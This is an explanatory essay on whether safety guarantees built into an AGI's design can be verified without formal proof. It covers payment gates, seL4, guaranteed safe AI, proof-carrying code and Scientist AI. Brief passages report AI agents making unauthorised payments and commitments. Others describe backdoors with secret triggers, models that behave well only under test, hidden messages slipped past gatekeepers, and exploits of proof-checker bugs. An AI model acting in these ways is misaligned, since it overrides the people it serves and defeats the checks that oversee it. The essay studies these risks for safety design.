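# Can a safety guarantee built into an AGI's design be verified without formal methods?

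## What a built-in safety guarantee claims and what verifying it involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across most subjects. Its developers can base the case for its safety on how it behaves in tests and in use, or on how they built it, for example on its architecture, its training method, or the fact that it reasons in sentences a person can read. A design-level guarantee is a claim, made before anyone examines a system's behaviour, that the system is safe because of how its developers built or trained it.

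Engineers already rely on built-in safety guarantees. A lift has a brake that springs shut when the cable goes slack, and an inspector who understands the brake does not need to snap a thousand cables to trust it. Such guarantees are harder to provide for AI. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the phrase "safety by design" for attempts to build AI systems with safety guarantees, and observe that most of these attempts either avoid neural networks or depart greatly from the standard way of training them. Their example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Another research programme, guaranteed safe AI, requires mathematical proof. Whether we should believe a guarantee without such a proof depends on exactly what it claims and what someone would have to examine to check it.

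### One rule and four places to put it

Suppose an assistant manages a person's bank account, paying bills, shopping and moving savings around, and its developer says that its core design ensures it never transfers money without the account holder's approval. This rule is less demanding than "never harm anyone", and companies already sell products that should follow something like it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes the policy for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them, and required safeguards such as explicit confirmation for risky steps like completing a purchase. AARP, citing a Washington Post columnist, reports that Operator nonetheless spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation.

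A checker's job depends on whether the developer put the rule in a written instruction, the training objective, the trained weights, or ordinary code around the model.

A written instruction, such as "ask the account holder before any transfer", is part of the text a model receives before it starts work. Anyone can confirm that the instruction is there. It is harder to find out whether the model follows it every time, including when a web page contains text urging the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, near-identical files and complicated permissions, where there was always a safe way to finish the task. Without a written confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 38.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. The policy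 helped the older model much more, but both models still made some unauthorised transactions.

If the rule is part of the training objective, the developer has written it into the score that training tries to raise, for instance by deducting points whenever the assistant moves money unasked. A checker would examine the scoring rule, the practice tasks, and the grader (often another AI model) for unapproved transfers that escape the penalty. But even a flawless scoring rule determines only what training rewarded, and the assistant will face situations that training didn't include. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a successor to Operator, to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers altogether. In the company's tests, it refused 89.0% of the time (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

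The developer might instead say that the rule is now in the weights, the numbers set during training. A checker would then have to examine what those numbers compute, an unusual task explained below.

Finally, the rule could sit in ordinary code. The model can only send a proposal (payee, amount, account) to a small program that holds the bank credentials. The program shows the proposal on the account holder's phone and waits for confirmation before paying. A checker reads a few hundred lines of code and then makes sure that no other route leads to the money. The second task is easy to forget, but an assistant that has the customer's password can bypass any confirmation step its developer built. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources at several banks, that third-party agents are getting into customers'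 accounts and sometimes acting beyond their instructions. Many of the banks are now trying to enforce a limit themselves by restricting agents to read-only access.

Code around a model can also just keep records, which is much weaker than blocking a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each participant, for use when someone disputes a transaction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that these records don't help when the agent buys something its user never approved.

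### Why nobody can read the rule in the weights

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training, and not from rules that a programmer wrote. In the simplest kind of neural network, each layer takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds another list $b$, and passes the result through a fixed bending function $\sigma$:

$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma(W h + b)$$

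The program that carries this out is short, and the same program would run an assistant that always asks or one that never asks. The two differ only in $W$ and $b$, which in a large model hold many billions of numbers.

Training starts with more or less random numbers, measures how well the network scores, adjusts every number slightly to raise the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody writes a line such as "if there is no approval, stop". So a regulator who demands the source code will receive the code that runs the network and the code that trains it, but won't find the rule about money in either. At most, the training code contains a penalty that someone hoped would produce the rule.

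The weights are still a definite mathematical object, so a theorem about them is possible in principle. But if a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5000}$ different texts a thousand pieces long, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once. The theorem would also need a formula for which of those texts contain an approval, and nobody has one. Dung and Mai attribute the difficulty to the nature of networks, which are highly non-linear statistical models of often chaotic processes, including human behaviour.

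### What a formal proof would establish

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing a specification, which states exactly what a system must or must not do, and proving that a model of the system meets it. The model is a mathematical description that can be as detailed as the program's own code. Formal verification is a proof, usually checked by a machine, that the system meets the specification in every case the specification covers.

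A first specification for the assistant might require that whenever it executes a transfer $x$ at a time $t$, the account holder approved $x$ at some earlier time $s$.

$$\text{executed}(x,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s<t:\ \text{approved}(x,s)$$

This formula has gaps that are easy to miss. If $x$ is just a payee and an amount, one approval of the rent allows the assistant to pay it twice, or every day. A better version makes each approval valid for one transfer and gives it an expiry date. An assistant that never pays anyone also satisfies the formula, so ensuring that the bills get paid requires a further specification. Writing the rule formally exposes such gaps, and many engineers value it for this even when no proof follows.

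A verifier is any procedure that examines a system and either certifies it or does not. It is sound if it never certifies something false, so no assistant that can make an unapproved transfer gets the certificate. It is complete if it certifies everything true of the kind it covers, so every assistant that obeys the rule gets one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Safety still requires it, because an unsound verifier can certify unsafe systems, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some safe ones.

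Every proof also has a trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted: the specification, the program that checks the proof, the hardware, and the description of the surrounding world. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another). seL4 has machine-checked proofs that connect security properties to a specification, the specification to the C code and, on some processors, the C code to the binary that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that no device bypasses the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the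 hardware model, which do not include timing. With such a list, a sceptic can examine a handful of specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

Proofs about working software have also become much more ordinary. Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. Lean (2026), the project behind it, describes how SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, is being verified while engineers rewrite it in the programming language Rust. A tool translates the Rust code into a form that supports proofs in Lean. The engineers write code as they normally would, and the proofs adapt when the code changes. Such methods can readily handle a payment gate of a few hundred lines.

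"Without formal methods" here means without a mathematical proof about a model of the system. A pen-and-paper proof counts as formal, and checking it by machine mainly adds confidence that it contains no mistakes. Extensive testing, careful reading of the training recipe, inspection of the network's internals and well-organised expert arguments are not formal methods, however good they are.

### The chain from wish to world

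Four links connect the account holder's wish to the money in the account, and a guarantee is no more reliable than the least reliable link.

No proof can show that a specification captures what people want, because what people want is not a mathematical object. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* describes a case from The New York Times in which an American entrepreneur asked an AI agent to find a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the entrepreneur slept, the agent negotiated and accepted a commitment to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, without authorisation. An assistant with a proved rule about transfers could do the same and remain within its specification, because accepting a commitment to pay is not a transfer.

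"Approval" is no easier to define. Engadget notes that under US laws such as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, giving an agent access to an account would count as a voluntary act by the user, so the bank would not have to refund the money. A specification that used this definition of approval would permit nearly everything the account holder fears. More generally, according to the Lean reference manual, the checker's mark of success is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. People can gather evidence of that correspondence by testing the wording on awkward cases and studying incidents, but they cannot prove it.

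Proof works well for showing that a design meets its specification, provided that the design is precise. Suppose the design states that only the gate holds the bank credentials, that the gate pays only what the account holder has confirmed, and that each confirmation can be used only once, before it expires. These statements imply the specification, whatever the model proposes. The proof can assume that the model might output anything, so it does not depend on the model's intelligence or training. If the design states only that training penalises unapproved transfers, proving anything about transfers requires a further premise about what such training produces, and that premise is an empirical claim.

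A proof can show that the gate's code matches its design, as one does for seL4. For a rule in the weights, the evidence that the trained system matches the design comes mostly from tests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and the 6.8% is what remained in its adversarial tests with that training alone.

The proof about the gate assumes that, once the system is in use, the person holding the phone is the account holder, the screen shows the real payee, and the bank's interface does what its documentation says. A developer can describe some of this mathematically in a world model and prove things about the model, but only observation can show that the model fits the world. seL4 states that even with mathematical proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

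One assumption in this last link looks especially weak for an AGI. The gate checks that the account holder pressed the button, but it cannot check why. An assistant that could talk its owner into a foolish payment would satisfy every formal condition above. Better code in the gate does not fix this, and the problem grows as the system becomes more capable.

### How strong a claim is

Developers use the word "never" for claims of quite different strength. The strongest is that the rule holds in every case. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and testing can establish it only if there are few enough cases to try them all. The normal way to establish it is a proof, which always depends on the trusted base being correct.

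A weaker claim is that the rule holds with a stated probability, which tests can support. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand, and showing that it is below one in a million requires three million. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the assistant, and they may not when an attacker chooses the situation. A proof can also give a probability if the model of the system includes chance, but that probability depends on the model's assumptions.

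The weakest claim is that nobody has seen a failure so far. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before completing financial transactions in 100.0% of the relevant cases. Adversarial tests the following year found unauthorised transactions by newer models. The results do not contradict each other, because both the models and the tests differed, and a perfect score applies only to the test that produced it. OpenAI acknowledges this limit for another evaluation, in which it planted decoy services that a model could attack to cheat on a hard hacking task. GPT-6 Astra attacked none of them, but OpenAI writes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

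### What 21 proved predicates cover

In one small project from 2026, a real proof accompanies a much larger claim. Evangale Jooste, a self-taught researcher working alone in Cape Town, is designing SEVERANT, an AI architecture with seven layers. One layer, L6, holds ethical rules. It is not trained, its contents go into memory that no software can rewrite, and it is supposed to constrain the training of every other layer. *SEVERANT*, Jooste's funding application, reports 21 predicates verified in Lean and passes on all 19 adversarial tests. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in a given case, such as "this action deceives the user".

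The proofs cover only the rules themselves, showing that they are consistent with one another and that those protecting human life take precedence. This has some value, because no system can obey rules that contradict each other, and people are bad at spotting contradictions among 21 conditions. For the bank assistant, the equivalent would be a proof that "never transfer without approval" is compatible with "pay the bills on time", plus a ruling on which takes precedence when the rent is due and the account holder is not awake to approve the payment.

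All of that work lies within the specification. It leaves open whether the predicates capture what people mean by deception or harm, and how the system decides that a particular action in messy circumstances falls under a predicate. If a learned component makes that decision, the proof doesn't rule out its mistakes. As for the link to trained weights, Jooste lists training another layer under L6 as a future milestone and calls it the first demonstration that verified constraints can shape weights at meaningful scale.

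Jooste's later account, in Manifund's *SEVERANT*, is more guarded. The architecture has been fully specified but not trained. Several proof obligations remain open, Jooste wrote all 41 test scenarios that the safety rules now pass, and no outsider has formally reviewed the work. The checking now uses a verification language and compiler that Jooste built, so trusting the results also means trusting a new and little-tested program.

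The same account makes two structural claims that a proof about the design could support. The first is that the self-improvement layer has no way to write to the safety layer. The seL4 proofs establish much the same kind of property for programs on a computer. The second is that two separate reasoning layers construct each safety verdict, so that corrupting one cannot produce a false verdict. A proof could show that the verdict needs both layers to agree. But whether two trained layers would make the same mistake on the same input depends on their weights, and SEVERANT has none yet to examine.

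## The view that only a proof can verify a guarantee

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the strictest position on built-in safety, that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They want everything around the AGI, from data centres to laboratory equipment, to block any action that lacks a proof of safety. The AGI's intentions would then matter much less, and they do not ask for a proof that its intentions are good.

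### The case that testing missed

Three million clean trials support the claim that an assistant makes an unapproved transfer less than once in a million attempts. A bank could probably accept that rate if failures came at random, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause them. There are $10^{5000}$ possible texts a thousand tokens long. If one in a million of them causes an unapproved transfer, that is $10^{4994}$ texts, and a thief needs only one. Tegmark and Omohundro expect every AGI to hack as well as the best human hackers, and conclude that a hostile AGI will very probably find a flaw where no proof of safety exists. However intelligent the AGI is, it cannot find a counterexample to a true theorem, because there isn't one.

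Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give examples of what tests miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A model might also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. Even accurate test results can stop holding when conditions change. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only until other drivers learn they can cut in front of it.

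They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but less clearly for the value of proof. Bridge engineers calculate loads from a model of the structure and add a margin for whatever the model leaves out, which is less rigorous than a machine-checked theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less than Tegmark and Omohundro do, accepting a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm where a full proof is out of reach.

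The argument is strongest when an opponent can search freely for a failure. If a bank freezes an account after the first suspicious request, a thief gets only one guess, so the failure rate matters again. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can search for failures in private for as long as they like.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification.

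The bank assistant shows why a world model is necessary. A verifier can check a rule that concerns only the assistant's output, such as "never send more than £500", by looking at the payment. To check a rule about an outcome, such as "never leave the account holder unable to pay the rent", the verifier needs a description of when wages arrive, what the bank charges and which other bills are due.

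Nobody knows all of this exactly, so the framework allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Modellers can put a probability on some things, such as wages arriving a day late. For others they have no defensible probability, and they use a whole set of models instead. In simplified form, the guarantee for an AI system $A$ is then

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid A) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

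Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world models that the modellers cannot rule out, $P_M$ is the probability according to a model $M$ in that set, and $\delta$ is the risk society has decided to accept. A formal proof that harm never happens is the special case $\delta = 0$.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so a 4 on one scale isn't equivalent to a 4 on another.

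| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
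| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural components standing for human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by humans | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
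| 7 | | Everything humans want, in all contexts | Eventual coverage, likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | A known bound on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

In these terms, a written instruction to ask before any transfer is a Level 2 specification, because a black-box model interprets it. The rule in the payment gate is Level 3. Almost all current testing of AI models falls in the lower half of the verifier column. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only Levels 8 to 10 in that column strong enough. They consider Level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people don't have to read the proof if they trust the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

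One system can combine levels of strictness. A household robot might have a very strict model of its own motors and a loose model of the family it works for. This is sensible engineering, but the guarantee about the family is only as good as the loose model.

### Proofs that travel with the program

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication, no matter who found them or why.

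Proof-carrying code applies this to software. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, originally for modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain kinds of mix-up between data. The checker $C$ has to be sound: for every program $x$ and every purported proof $p$,

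$$C(x,p) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ satisfies the specification}$$

This condition does not depend on who produced $x$ and $p$, so a false proof fails even if a brilliant, hostile AGI submits it.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating a proof that it does. In their proposal, humans would write the specification, with AI helping to find omissions, and AI would do the other three steps. Hardware would then run only programs that have a valid proof. They compare this restriction on the software to a law of physics.

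They expect that the powerful programs people end up running will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. Instead, a network would discover how to do something, and AI would rewrite the discovery as ordinary code with a proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds thinks hand-structured software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers who insist on such software will lose to those who don't. This objection is hard to dismiss because nobody has written a conventional program that converses as well as a language model.

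A second version avoids the problem by keeping the network and requiring a proof for each action. Suppose an AI plans tomorrow's output for the power stations on a grid. It submits the plan with a proof that no line exceeds its limit under any demand pattern the specification covers. A small gatekeeper program checks the proof and passes the plan on if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it rejects the plan and keeps yesterday's safe settings. The engineers need to understand the grid, the specification and the gatekeeper, but not how the AI produces its plans.

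Requiring an AI to prove that its output is acceptable works only for tasks where people can formally specify what "acceptable" means. Even then, thousands of plans may pass, and the AI chooses among them. A hostile system could use that choice to send a hidden message or to favour plans that cause problems the specification doesn't cover. One proposed remedy is to demand a further proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to provide it. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, though a tighter specification can narrow the choice.

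*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) suggests replacing the written proof with an interactive one, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover and each round reduces the chance that a false claim survives. A standard example is checking the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Suppose a powerful machine reports that $AB = C$. The verifier picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so a false claim survives 100 independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-100}$.

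Carlson hopes that a less powerful generation of AGI, or people, could check a more powerful one in this way. The remaining risk is negligible for practical purposes and, unlike a failure rate from ordinary tests, does not depend on guessing which situations will arise. But someone still has to write down what safe behaviour is, because Carlson's method needs the AGI's behaviour controls as axioms and rules before it can translate them into prime numbers.

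### What a proof costs now

The main practical complaint about formal methods used to be their cost. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving software free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

Mathematicians faced the same problem. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees were 99% sure it was right. Hales's project to check it by machine then ran from January 2003 to August 2014, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts.

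AI has greatly shortened such delays. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to de Moura, Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help. Months later, AI completed the formalisation in 11 days. Anthropic's version is 13 million lines long.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Around 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Buzzard's Xena project. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none with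 Lean code, over a sign error. Three is a small number, but a proof checker can catch sign errors that human referees miss.

The largest example so far came six weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read it all. One independent checking program took 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, according to Xataka. People had to inspect the definition of the hypothesis themselves, but it fits on a single line and was already in Lean's standard mathematical library.

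De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed the library's tests, and proved the code correct. People had not expected this so soon. The main theorem is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, for every compression level and every file under a gibibyte.

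So AI can now do much of the third and fourth steps of proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro called really hard in 2023. People still have to write the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this as a good division of labour, because checking that a formal statement matches its informal meaning takes far less work than checking the proof, but warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Even in mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether a proof answers the intended question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Moura says that the proof passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians were still debating whether it answers the original question. If experts can disagree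 about a problem with an official written statement, defining "harm" formally will not be easy.

### Where verified software has failed

The record of verified software supports both sides. Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the seL4 microkernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The attacks were part of HACMS, a US military research programme, and very little ordinary software could survive them.

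Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The mathematics was correct, but it relied on the false assumption that the hardware behaves as described. seL4's developers openly state that their proofs rely on the same assumption.

The engineer who writes kirancodes.me soon had Claude attack lean-zip, the AI-verified version of zlib, overnight. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many odd inputs, and wrote 48 files that imitated known weaknesses in zlib. After more than 105 million runs, it had found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that crashed the program.

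jmason.ie (2026) relays the engineer's finding that both underlying bugs lay outside the proofs. One let an attacker halt the program, because nobody had written a specification that forbade it. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only archives that the library itself made, but an attacker can send any file. The other bug was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs every Lean program and that the proofs assume is correct.

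Two bugs after 105 million attempts is an excellent result for a compression library, but it is less reassuring as a model for controlling an AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary that will find the one case everybody missed. Such an adversary will also look for missing specifications and faults in the runtime, so their assumption counts against the trusted base just as it counts against testing. Proof still helps a great deal because it reduces the area defenders have to watch, but an adversary can still attack whatever the proof doesn't cover.

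The proof checker is itself part of that area. In July 2026 Lean released a fix for a bug in its kernel, the small core that makes the final check of every proof. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem, true or false, although the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was not affected. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated another bug that made stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 appear to accept a tiny bogus proof.

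Lean's developers responded by using more checkers and proving things about them. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes building con-leche, a proof checker with its own formal proof of correctness, after a spike of such bugs. Some people worried that an AI would exploit one instead of producing a real proof, but Breitner has not seen any AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when the Riemann proof appeared, the Lean community ran it through several checkers, including con-leche, using a copy that kept any malicious code in the original files from interfering. Together these measures make the checker one of the most trustworthy parts of the verification process. Xena cautions that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and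 that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers.

### The proof is about a model

Hatfield-Dodds makes the main objection to guaranteed safe AI. A verifier shows that the AI is safe according to a specification and a world model, but someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, which is the hard part. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

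The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier expressed a similar doubt, which appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). A proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel suspected that the only AGI designs anyone could prove safe in advance would be fictitious ones that need an infeasible amount of computing. New physics is probably the smallest concern. Proofs about software fail for much more ordinary reasons, as happened with lean-zip, and most of the danger from an AGI would come through people, companies and computer networks, which nobody can describe with equations as good as those of physics.

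Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first, that a world model can include its own unreliability. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and that a proof shows the AI to be safe for $n$ steps according to the model. Then the AI will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an error $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand per step, the formula gives a guarantee of about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. An assistant that acts every minute takes 1,000 steps in under 17 hours. A useful guarantee therefore needs a tiny $\epsilon$, a short run between fresh checks, or both. Because $\epsilon$ has to come from observation, the guarantee also has the same limits as the tests used to estimate it.

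They also propose to model people by listing every action a person might take, without predicting which one they will choose. Such a model can be sound without being precise. It works well for the payment gate, where the proof holds even if the account holder may press any button at any time. It is harder to use for proving that the assistant never talks its owner into a ruinous investment. If the model allows the owner to agree to anything, the only assistant that passes is one that never mentions investments. If the model restricts how people respond to persuasion, it becomes a theory of human psychology, and somebody has to show that the theory is right. Nobody has shown how to make such a model both safe and useful.

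Another reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately, so people can build good models too. This seems to me the weakest reply.

A safety proof has to cover every possible course of action, whereas a planner has to predict only the one it intends to take and can correct itself along the way. A planner can therefore know one weakness well enough to exploit it without understanding the whole system.

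Their last reply is better. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. Testing, for example, assumes that future situations will resemble the tested ones. With a world model, these beliefs are at least written down, so others can challenge them. But this reply defends guaranteed safe AI only as good practice, and leaves open whether anyone can write a model good enough for an AGI that acts freely in the world. If nobody can, the proof is available only for narrower systems.

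### Testing the objection on DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and critics of formal verification often use them as an example. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has described a scenario in which a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. In their scheme, the design software would refuse any design that was not provably safe for humans, and the synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. For every sequence $s$, the obvious specification is

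$$\text{made}(s) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{harmful}(s)$$

Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the point, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

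Defenders have since described a humbler version. A biosafety board keeps a list $W$ of approved sequences, and the proof covers only the machine:

$$\text{made}(s) \Rightarrow s \in W$$

It is feasible to build a DNA synthesiser that provably makes only permitted sequences. A computer can easily compare a sequence with a list, and engineers could verify the code that does this much as they verified the seL4 microkernel. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. If the hardware resists tampering, an AGI could not trick such a machine into making a sequence that isn't permitted.

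However, the second formula implies the first only if everything on the list is harmless, and the board's biologists have to judge whether it is. They must also consider whether a customer could join several approved fragments into something dangerous. And a laboratory that wants a new vaccine needs a sequence that is not yet on any list, so the biologists have to make the same hard judgement for each new order.

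A more ambitious proposal would include some of the biology in the proof. It would model how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. The model can be crude as long as it errs towards refusal, though it would then reject some useful gene therapies. The proposal is beyond current science, as its defenders accept, and it covers only one way of doing harm, so it would approve a virus that destroys wheat.

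The objection therefore holds against a proof that DNA is safe, but not against a proof that a machine obeys a list. The second proof is worth having, but it guarantees only that the machine obeys the list, not that the DNA is safe.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the largest public test of these ideas, has moved in the same direction, though for different reasons. It began in mid-2024 with £59 million in funding. It set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers.

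In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team and redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would soon have many of the required abilities. The programme later dropped a funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme projected, and its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved wrong.

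Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann is funding research into how people can examine them.

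ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each verified system.

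## The view that the way a system is trained can carry the guarantee

Today's working proofs cover ordinary code, such as a payment gate, and they protect people whatever the model intends. Some researchers want a guarantee about the model itself. They accept that nobody can read a rule off billions of weights, so they look at the process that sets the weights. They argue that training will very probably not produce a system that steers the world if nothing in training ever favours one.

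The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps to lead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as "safe by design" and used no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics. Its guarantee covers a system that only estimates how probable statements are.

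### From a web page to a released answer

A language model first learns to continue human text. That text reflects what people want, so a model that continues it well may pick up their drives too. The builders of a Scientist AI would therefore rewrite every source before training, a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. They would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts. They would enter nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the speaker, place and date. For example, a Flat Earth web page would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards.

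Whether the Earth really accelerates upwards is now a separate question, which cannot be read directly from the data. For any record of the form "A claimed X", the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. In the bank example, a scam email that says "send £5,000 now" is recorded as the fact that a certain address sent those words on a certain day, so the system has an event to explain rather than an instruction to obey. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against instructions that attackers hide in text.

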